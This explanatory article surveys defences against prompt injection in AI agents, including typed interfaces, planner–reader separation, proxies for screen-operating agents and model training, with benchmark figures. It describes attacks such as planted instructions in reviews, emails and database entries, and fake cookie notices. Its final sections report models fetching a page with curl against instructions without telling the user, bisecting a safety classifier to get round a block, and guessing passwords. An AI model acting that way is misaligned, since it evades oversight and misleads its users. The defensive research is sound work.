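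Only one attack succeeded, across roughly 950 trials per model. A user had asked o4-mini-high to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the hotel reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. They are right that the types didn't fail, but the attacker's recommendation still reached the user, and a less attentive user might have followed it.

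It is unclear how strictly this version enforced purity. According to the agent's instructions, any side effect inside `map` happens immediately, so functions such as `sendMoney` may have worked there. If so, hidden text could have led the second model to supply an attacker's account number, and the type checker would not have blocked the payment. However, no attack in the banking tests succeeded.

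Eight attacks succeeded against LACUNA in the same four settings. Zhao and colleagues point out that the types can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability that the task legitimately grants.

### Harm that passes the type checker

The compiler checks what a program can access, but not whether it does what the user wanted. The airline function `cancelReservation` takes a reservation number as a `String`, so a program that cancels the wrong passenger's booking still type-checks. As with other plain identifiers, the type does not connect the number to the customer who is asking. Requiring a handle for one of that customer's own bookings would rule out some of these mistakes.

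The same gap would matter for databases. To show developers how to extend the library, lampepfl sketches a function `query(sql: String)`, which sends a database any command written in SQL. A command that deletes every table is also a `String`, so an agent with this function could have destroyed PocketOS's data without causing a type error.

More exact types would help with some values. Zhao and colleagues suggest refinement types, which attach a condition to a type. For example, a payment function could accept only whole-number amounts up to 500. But *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) warns that its checker assumes that any function used in such a condition is pure, and fails silently if it isn't. Even with a condition on the amount, the compiler couldn't determine which invoice the user meant.

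An agent can also destroy secrets it can't read. A program can wrap any text and write it to a protected file. Glama's copy of the documentation gives the example of `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can be used to log in to a machine. A hijacked agent could overwrite the list, and if it added an attacker's key, the attacker might get in. Operators can block such writes, but the default setting allows them.

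Timing can also leak secrets. Code inside `map` could finish quickly if the first bit of a secret is 0 and slowly if it is 1, and the agent could learn the bit from how long its program took. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee. At one bit per call, an agent that could do this reliably would recover a 256-bit key in 256 calls.

Outside commands are a larger gap, because the compiler can't check what another program does. Odersky and colleagues advise operators to allow only specific safe commands and to add a sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach. One of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, Scala's build tool, but `sbt` runs code from a project's build files. An agent that can edit those files and start `sbt` can therefore run code that the compiler never checked under safe mode. The sample settings in Glama's copy also allow `java` and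 `make`, which raise the same problem.

Newer versions also let a program send wrapped text to approved websites, for instance to log in with a secret it never sees. But if anyone can publish on one of those sites, a hijacked agent might post the secret there. Microsoft's handles are narrower, since each permits one operation at one destination.

### Writing the typed interface

Someone has to write the functions that the agent's programs call. Odersky and colleagues put the reusable part at about 1,000 lines of Scala, written once for all agents. The airline and shop interfaces each took a few hundred more lines, about as many as the tool descriptions they replaced. Agents can draft these interfaces for people to review. The compiler checks a typical program in under a second.

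The interface is short but needs careful review, because an error in a function marked `@assumeSafe` affects every program that calls it. Scala's documentation gives the example of an email function that shows each message to the user and sends it only if the user agrees. The compiler can ensure that the agent has no other way to send mail, but stopping a harmful message still depends on how carefully the user reads it, as it did with `draft_reply`.

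The operator also decides what counts as secret. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala*, an introduction for programmers, warns that an agent becomes much less useful if it can't read the files and emails it works on. But if the operator marks too little as secret, the agent can read sensitive data. By default, TACIT wraps files in places where secrets are usually kept, such as `.env` and `.ssh`. TACIT would have given PocketOS's agent the token it found as ordinary text, unless the file containing it matched one of these patterns.

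## Planners that never see untrusted content, and agents that click on screens

CaMeL, the system Odersky and colleagues compared with TACIT, never shows the model that decides what to do anything an outsider could have written.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this separation in 2023. One language model, the planner, reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. Another, the reader, processes emails, web pages and files but has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and his colleagues built CaMeL around the idea. CaMeL's planner writes a complete Python program before any untrusted text arrives. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

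*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft that plans one tool call at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planner receives only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to the next tool without reading the text.

### One request, step by step

One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to read the latest three emails and, if one of them asks for a meeting, create the calendar event. A planner like CaMeL's might write this program:

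```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
wanted = ask_reader("Does any email ask for a meeting?", emails, yes_or_no)
if wanted:
    details = ask_reader("Extract date, time and participants", emails, event)
    set_event(details)
```

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has seen no email.
2. The interpreter fetches the emails and stores their text under the name `emails`.
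3. It gives the text to the reader with the first question, and accepts only yes or no as an answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the reader fills in a form with the date, time and participants.
5. The interpreter passes the form to the calendar.

Suppose one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The planner never reads it. The reader may be completely fooled by it, but can only return a yes, a no or a filled-in form. No line of the program sends mail, so forwarding the mailbox is inexpressible during this request. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan made from trusted information alone.

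The attacker can still make the reader return "yes" when nobody has asked for a meeting, and the program then takes the branch that creates an event. The attacker can also make the reader include the attacker's address among the participants, and may then receive an invitation. Control-flow integrity permits all of this because the plan already contained each action.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that a phishing message could persuade a user to give the planner a harmful prompt directly. The paper also shows how a plan can leak a secret without sending it. If a program requests a web page a number of times equal to a secret value, anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the value by counting the requests.

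### Rules for what untrusted text may influence

FIDES limits the remaining influence by labeling each value with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Text that combines two sources may go only to people who may read both, much like the budgets in ChainCaps. An operator can require a trusted recipient for every message while letting the body come from an untrusted web page. A similar rule for the calendar would keep out the attacker's address, but also any genuine participant whose name appears only in an email.

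*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) applies this rule to every tool that changes something. The system makes a change only if the user has stated or confirmed each recipient, amount, object and web address involved. None of 13,935 attacks on 15 mostly small models succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4 percent without protection. About a tenth of the failures were requests for confirmation, which the tests never answered and counted as failures.

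The meeting request poses a further problem for FIDES because its planner chooses each step in turn and so needs the yes-or-no answer, which comes from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues therefore also label answers by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among eight options carries three, and free text has no fixed limit. An operator may decide that one bit is too little to hold an instruction and let the planner act on yes-or-no answers.

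A planner that asks enough questions about a text can still reconstruct it from single-bit answers. For this reason, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted FIDES to agents that operate a screen, let the planner reuse any one variable at most five times. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so their results provide little evidence of how well this feature works.

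### Tasks that a blind planner cannot do

Costa and colleagues give an exact definition of the tasks that suit a planner of this kind. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data are d, and let D be all the data the agent might encounter. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Sending the top three emails to a colleague is data independent, because the same two calls work for any emails. The meeting request is data dependent, but it has only two cases, and a program can cover both with a branch. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is much harder. The list could contain anything, so no planner can write the program without reading it.

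The table shows how GPT-4o did on AgentDojo without any attack. The middle column applies FIDES's rules to an ordinary agent that reads everything, so one untrusted email can block its later actions. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as data dependent.

| Setting | Unprotected | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules | Data-dependent tasks |
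|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same rules, which is the paper's headline result. An operator deciding whether to adopt it would instead compare it with the unprotected agent, and its task completion rate is 16 to 46 points lower than that agent's. The number of successful attacks fell from 152 to zero by the team's own count. (AgentDojo's automatic checks recorded three, which the team judged to be scoring errors.) Without the rules, the planner could open any variable, and 21 attacks succeeded.

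Many of the banking tasks failed by design. In these, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made needless calls.

### Why screens are the hard case

These designs rely on tools with fixed meanings. `send_email(to, body)` always sends an email, so a rule can restrict its recipient. A computer-use agent instead looks at screenshots and issues actions such as `click(x, y)`. Depending on what is at that point on the screen, the same click may close a notice, delete a file or confirm a payment. A rule about `click` can't distinguish these cases. The planner also can't predict where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it.

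Foerster and colleagues nevertheless got CaMeL to operate a screen by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. At each stage, the reader describes what is visible, and a separate model call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is open". The program then picks a branch, the reader supplies the coordinates of the right button, and the interpreter clicks there.

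As a result, plans for screens are much longer. The average CaMeL plan has 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, compared with 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches for screens, where any one run leaves about half of the plan unused. Even with so many branches, the planner may not foresee the right route. One task asks for the natural products database while the browser shows drugs.com. The link is under "Browse drugs by category", which few people would guess without looking around the site, and planners tended to leave the site for a general web search.

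Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working unprotected and with at most 15 steps, solved 109 of the 339 tasks that have an automatic check. On those 109 tasks, the protected version solved 62 (56.9 percent) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4 percent) on the first.

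The single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would get. Five attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded, and a failed attempt on a real account may already have changed something. The unprotected agent also had only one try at each task. However, the comparison favours that agent because the test includes only tasks it solved, and it would probably fail some of them on a second run.

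Protection reduced performance less for a smaller model, UI-TARS, which has 7 billion parameters and is trained to operate screens. It solved 60 of the 339 tasks without protection and 51 on the first attempt with it. The planner seems to matter more than the screen model, since three very different screen models finished within 3.3 percentage points of each other on those 60 tasks after five attempts.

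Planning everything in advance is also much cheaper than planning step by step. On 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the unprotected agent and cost $5.40 in total. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many and cost $76.07, because it calls the planner again at every step with the whole history.

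### Steering between planned branches

A plan with 40 branches gives an attacker many ways to influence the agent without adding an action. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Most of their plans for web tasks include a step that closes cookie notices. If an advertisement imitates such a notice, the reader may return the advertisement's position, and the agent then clicks it and opens the attacker's site. The attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity because the click was already in the plan.

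The team tried two defences. The first is a structural check that compares the reader's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the second combines that check with a second model that inspects the screenshot. The structural check caught the fake notice in six of ten trials, and the combined check caught a harder version in five of ten. The structural check also raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks, and the combined check on three.

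An attacker still has a harder time causing serious harm than with an ordinary agent. To steal money this way, the attacker needs a user whose task already involves a payment, and must consistently deceive the model that reads the screen at least twice, once about the recipient and once about the confirmation button.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that applies fixed rules to the web request a click causes instead of to the click itself. Before the agent looks at any page, the planner lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. A proxy then compares every outgoing request with the list for the current branch, much as Microsoft's proxy does for its operations agent. If the agent clicked the fake notice, the proxy would block the resulting request because its destination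 isn't on the list.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested 74 attacks that ordinary agents could also face. They succeeded 90.5 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8 percent against the earlier CaMeL design, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection against this kind of attack. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97 percent of its utility on harmless tasks. The team built the benchmark for this test itself, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks.

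COBRA needs an approved description of a website to distinguish between operations on that site. Without one, it can control only which sites the agent contacts. COBRA also can't detect actions that stay on the computer, such as deleting a local file, and doesn't limit how often the agent repeats a permitted request.

It also doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true. If a user says to pay a supplier once the goods have arrived, a false delivery notice could trigger a payment to the right supplier at the wrong time. COBRA asks the user about such a condition if the planner recognises that only an untrusted page can settle it, so this protection again depends on the planner's judgment.

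### Protected agents that are unsafe together

Jiang and colleagues showed that permitted tool calls can combine into a forbidden effect. The same can happen with whole agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL. An orchestrator delegates parts of the user's request to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One database entry contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

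The database agent fetches the entries, but neither its planner nor the orchestrator's planner reads them. The orchestrator's program has the reader summarise the entries, then adds the summary after the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The combined text becomes the notification agent's user request. The notification agent's planner is supposed to trust its user, so it reads the attacker's instruction and adds an email to its plan. The tested system, running on GPT-5.2, sent the applicants' data to the outside address.

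Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests only from the one above it. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough that, for any tool, some request makes the agent call it and return the result, and for any two tools, some request makes the agent call one and use its result in a call to the other. Calling a sub-agent counts as using a tool.

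Now take any system of two or more agents in which some agent A has a tool that returns untrusted text.

- If A has a sub-agent, some request makes A use the tool and put the result into its instructions to the sub-agent. The sub-agent's planner then reads untrusted text.
- If A has no sub-agent, it has a parent. Some request makes the parent obtain the tool's result from A and then call A again with instructions that contain it. A's own planner then reads untrusted text.

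Either way, untrusted text can determine a plan, so the system lacks control-flow integrity even though each agent has it. The proof shows that at least one request exposes the system, not that most do. Its assumption is realistic for general-purpose agents, since much of their work is passing one tool's result to another.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by splitting each call to a sub-agent into two parts. One is a plain instruction, such as "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content". The other is a set of variables that the sub-agent's program can use but its planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output, so the proof's second assumption no longer holds for instructions. The variables keep their labels, so rules about who may read a text still apply after one agent passes it to another.

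To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time without protection, 0.2 percent with separate protection and 0.0 percent with the repair. Most of the successes without protection came from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6 percent. The unprotected rate was 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

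The improvement from 0.2 to 0.0 percent is only about nine attacks, but all of them crossed between agents in the way the proof describes. An attacker who knew about this weakness would presumably succeed more often than these standard attacks did.

The repair relies on CaMeL's interpreter, which has a known flaw. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email meets some condition. If the variable stays "no", the interpreter may still label it as trusted, even though the email determined its value. The current software may therefore not always enforce the guarantee, although the guarantee holds for the design.

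### Whether the cost falls as models improve

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured utility without attacks on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo, and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance questions. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, so its MultiAgentDojo figures cover only the 45 it accepted.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, unprotected | Separate protection | With repair | MultiAgentDojo, unprotected | Separate protection | With repair |
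|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, separate protection lowered scores by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team concludes that more capable models lose less performance under the restrictions.

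The 13.4-point loss averages two very different results. GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points, while Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro lost. The overall average is high mainly because Flash-Lite, the weakest model, lost 43.8 points. Without it, the average is about 16. With 112 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly six to nine points, so AssetOpsBench alone shows little more than that a very weak model loses many points.

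MultiAgentDojo supports the claim better. Separate protection lowered GPT-4.1's score by 40.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 34.0, compared with 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 for Fable 5. FIDES also improved with a stronger model, completing 41 percent of tasks in the travel setting with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 percent of an ordinary agent, but they switched off the security rules for that comparison.

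Other results don't fit a steady trend. Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL on their 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough for a single graphics card. The models completed 24.9 percent of harmless tasks with CaMeL and 59.4 percent without protection, and they used more than three times as many tokens with CaMeL. On one model, 68 percent of runs produced no working program. More capable models didn't have significantly fewer of these failures across all 15, but within Google's Gemma 4 family the rate fell from 22.9 to 3.3 percent as model size increased.

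Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 on-screen tasks. GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1, each solved three on the first attempt, but within five attempts GPT-5 had solved 12 and GPT-5.1 had solved six. GPT-5 did better mainly because its later plans succeeded where the first had failed, whereas some other planners kept producing nearly the same plan. A newer model isn't necessarily a better planner, though 17 tasks are too few to rank the planners.

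These results make more sense if the loss in performance comes from two kinds of failure. Some failures are mistakes, such as a program that doesn't run, a mixed-up variable or a forgotten branch. Stronger models should make fewer of them, and GPT-5.5's small loss on AssetOpsBench suggests they can become rare. Others occur because the right next step depends on something the planner isn't allowed to read. A better planner can prepare more branches, but it still can't determine what is on an unseen to-do list. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures they examined to plans that the agent had fixed before it saw the data. The loss in performance will therefore probably keep shrinking for routine work, but much less for open-ended requests.

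A planner that can't see untrusted content can also do worse work in ways that benchmark scores miss. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to visit two people's websites and send each of them feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro's planner couldn't read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance. It told one owner that it was "very impressed with the clean design" of a page with only one line about its owner and an email address, plus the attacker's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed. A more careful planner would have asked the reader for an opinion of each site and sent that instead.

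## Training Claude models to resist hijacking: how far judgment has come

A web page can't hijack a planner that never reads it, but that planner can't give useful feedback on the page either. The alternative is to let the model read everything and train it to tell the user's wishes from an attacker's. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how well its Claude models do this. Its system cards, the reports it releases with new models, give attack success rates for several settings, with and without added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only one setting and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

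### How training produces judgment

Learning to predict text doesn't teach a language model to give a user's request priority over one in an email, so developers teach this in later training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in web pages or tool results. They generated examples in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one, and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The model also became more resistant to kinds of attack missing from the training examples.

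Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained models on pairs of answers. Each example contains a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. One answer, y₁, does what the user asked, and the other, y₂, obeys the injection. Training minimises

−log σ(β [log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂))]),

where p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ is an increasing function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result falls when y₁ becomes more likely or y₂ less likely, so the model learns to answer the user and pass over the injection.

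Anthropic trains Claude on whole tasks as well as single answers. In November 2025 it said that it hides injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. About 1 percent of attacks still succeeded against Opus 4.5, released that month, in a browser test where the attacker combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

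Anthropic also trains on a written statement of values called Claude's constitution. In the first version of this method, from 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles. A model then used the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and those choices became the reward for further training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the later stages of that model's training still aim for behaviour that fits the constitution.

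Ranking text by source works only if the model can tell where the text came from. When a user pastes a stranger's email into a message, the email gets the user's own rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but follows malicious instructions more readily than earlier models in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies that situation as text that people paste in themselves, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the changes developers need to handle. Permission systems that accept a destination only from the user have the same weakness if they treat everything in the user's message as the user's wish.

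### Two written codes, and a rule the model argued away

The constitution explains why Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of following. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and following a rule can do harm where it no longer serves its purpose. Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself first. The constitution therefore mostly gives reasons and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

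It also describes rules as the better choice when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. An agent that reads strangers' email gives them a chance to manipulate it, and if it can also move money, its mistakes could have severe consequences. Anthropic's own argument therefore supports fixed limits on such an agent.

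Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, relies more on rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail the task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to compare with Anthropic's.

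An incident at Anthropic shows why a developer might want that rule. During internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 couldn't open a web page with its normal tool. Its instructions said not to fetch pages with shell commands and, if the tool failed, to tell the user and suggest other ways to get the content. In its reasoning, the model called the instruction "unambiguous", but then argued that this reading would be absurd because it would put any page that depends on JavaScript out of reach. It fetched the page with `curl` and didn't tell the user. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity suggested some awareness that the action was deceptive.

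Asking what a rule is for is the kind of reasoning the constitution encourages, and here it led the model to an excuse. The model still failed by the constitution's standard, which includes honesty. It isn't clear that Microsoft's wording would have helped, because a model can also reinterpret "never work around a rule". In another incident, an earlier version of Opus 5 was in a sandbox and tried to search the web with a trick that a previous model had used in training. This sandbox lacked the flaw that the trick depends on, so the request failed regardless of what the model had concluded about its instructions.

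### Attack rates from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1

The published figures fell a long way in less than a year. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Opus 4.5 with what it considered very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat; Anthropic published that model's *System Card* (2026) in February. The rest come from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and its later card for Fable 5.1.

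| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, restricted setting | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
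| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

Only rows that use the same test can be compared. Opus 5 appears twice, and its rates at least doubled when Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test. On the enlarged test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the others. Results vary at least as much between benchmarks as between models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.8 percent of the time.

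Repeated attempts didn't behave like independent ones. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had had the same 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), instead of 63 percent. Attacks apparently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Opus 4.6's 78.6 percent may also reflect a count of scenarios, since it equals 11 out of 14 and Anthropic's later graphical tests use 14.

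The same pattern makes low averages misleading. In the July graphical test, 0.54 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All of them came in one scenario, where about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded. In the browser test, the average was 3.70 percent, but the successes all came from 11 of 129 scenarios, where about 43 percent of attempts worked. An operator whose agent does a task like one of those 11 would learn little from the average.

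The July card also compares models on the same tests. The figures below are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, and in June it had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, according to Anthropic. But in a browser it was hijacked about 32 times as often as Sonnet 5. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily more resistant to injection, and resistance learned in one setting may not carry over to another.

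Safeguards outside the model can improve these results a great deal. Anthropic's auto mode scans incoming tool results for injections and checks outgoing actions. With it, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The model and two additional learned judges achieved this result together. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent of scenarios, at 95 percent confidence.

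A safeguard can also make hijacking easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the version of a Mythos model with strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In the July card, 0.45 percent of coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, which was tested without this fallback. In the later card, 9.70 percent succeeded against Fable 5, which is the same underlying model but was tested with the fallback. Between the two cards, the success rate against Opus 5 also rose, from 0.56 to 2.68 percent, while the rate against Sonnet 5 stayed at about 0.3 percent.

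The switch to a more easily hijacked model probably explains part of the increase, but it may not explain all of it, because 9.70 percent is higher than the 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 in July. Anthropic also found that on Gray Swan's benchmark, runs answered by Opus 4.8 were no easier to hijack. Whatever the cause, anyone using Fable 5 as a coding agent gets the whole system, so the figure for Mythos 5 alone would badly understate the risk.

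### Attackers who respond to the defence

Most tests reuse known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tuned its attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. One of the 12 was a successor to SecAlign, so training on injected content was not enough by itself to stop an attacker who could study the trained model.

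Anthropic cites this work and tries to test against attackers who adapt, but only partly succeeds. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains an attacking program against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new one. The browser attacks in the Fable 5.1 card came from testing Opus 4.7. If the 129 scenarios in July used the same attacks, Opus 5's clean result with auto mode shows that old attacks no longer worked, but not that new ones would fail. Anthropic has also paid outside researchers to attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when the card appeared.

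The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, whose headline overstates the evidence, compares the zero result with OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic points out that its tests are harsh in other ways. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with every failure. This is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it applies less to mass attacks, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and needs only a few of their assistants to obey it.

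### Decisions that an interface leaves open

Some harms consist of ordinary, permitted actions. Anthropic tests whether a model can run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. A legitimate marketing agent might need similar tools. Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. That version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on a task to discourage people from voting for a candidate. The fully trained version refused the task. The two versions have similar abilities and the same tools, so the difference comes from training.

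Judgment can also separate the harmful part of a request from the rest. A tester asked Mythos 5.1 to write a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. A fixed rule would have to allow or forbid the whole request, unless its author had anticipated this case.

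The same model was less careful in another conversation. It repeatedly refused to invent a list of supporters with false identities, but while refusing it described how someone could make one.

Refusal matters most when the person asking is the authorised user, because the systems in the earlier cases mostly treat the user's wishes as legitimate. Anthropic tests its models on 61 malicious requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, running each request ten times. The requests include writing malware and software for secretly monitoring someone. In July, Opus 5 refused 89 percent of the time and complied with about 67 of the 610 attempts. An operator can't prevent this by removing a tool, since an agent that can write any program can also write malware. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar weakness in TACIT's tests, where it resisted every injection but revealed secrets to users who had a plausible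 story.

Judgment also affects how an agent chooses between permitted actions, such as restarting a machine or shutting it down. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take steps that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given.

### Mistakes without an attacker

The `curl` incident came from monitoring of Opus 5 inside Anthropic. The company found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model outputs it monitored. In one, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change. The model ran the classifier on its own machine, tested smaller and smaller pieces of the change until it found what had triggered the block, and worked around it. More rarely, the model tried to get into a service illegitimately. An early version guessed passwords after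 it was accidentally logged out. Anthropic concludes that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and wasn't pursuing an independent goal.

That rate is per output. If a task takes 200 outputs, about 2 percent of tasks would contain an attempt, assuming the outputs are independent. The rate also counts only the attempts that the monitoring caught.

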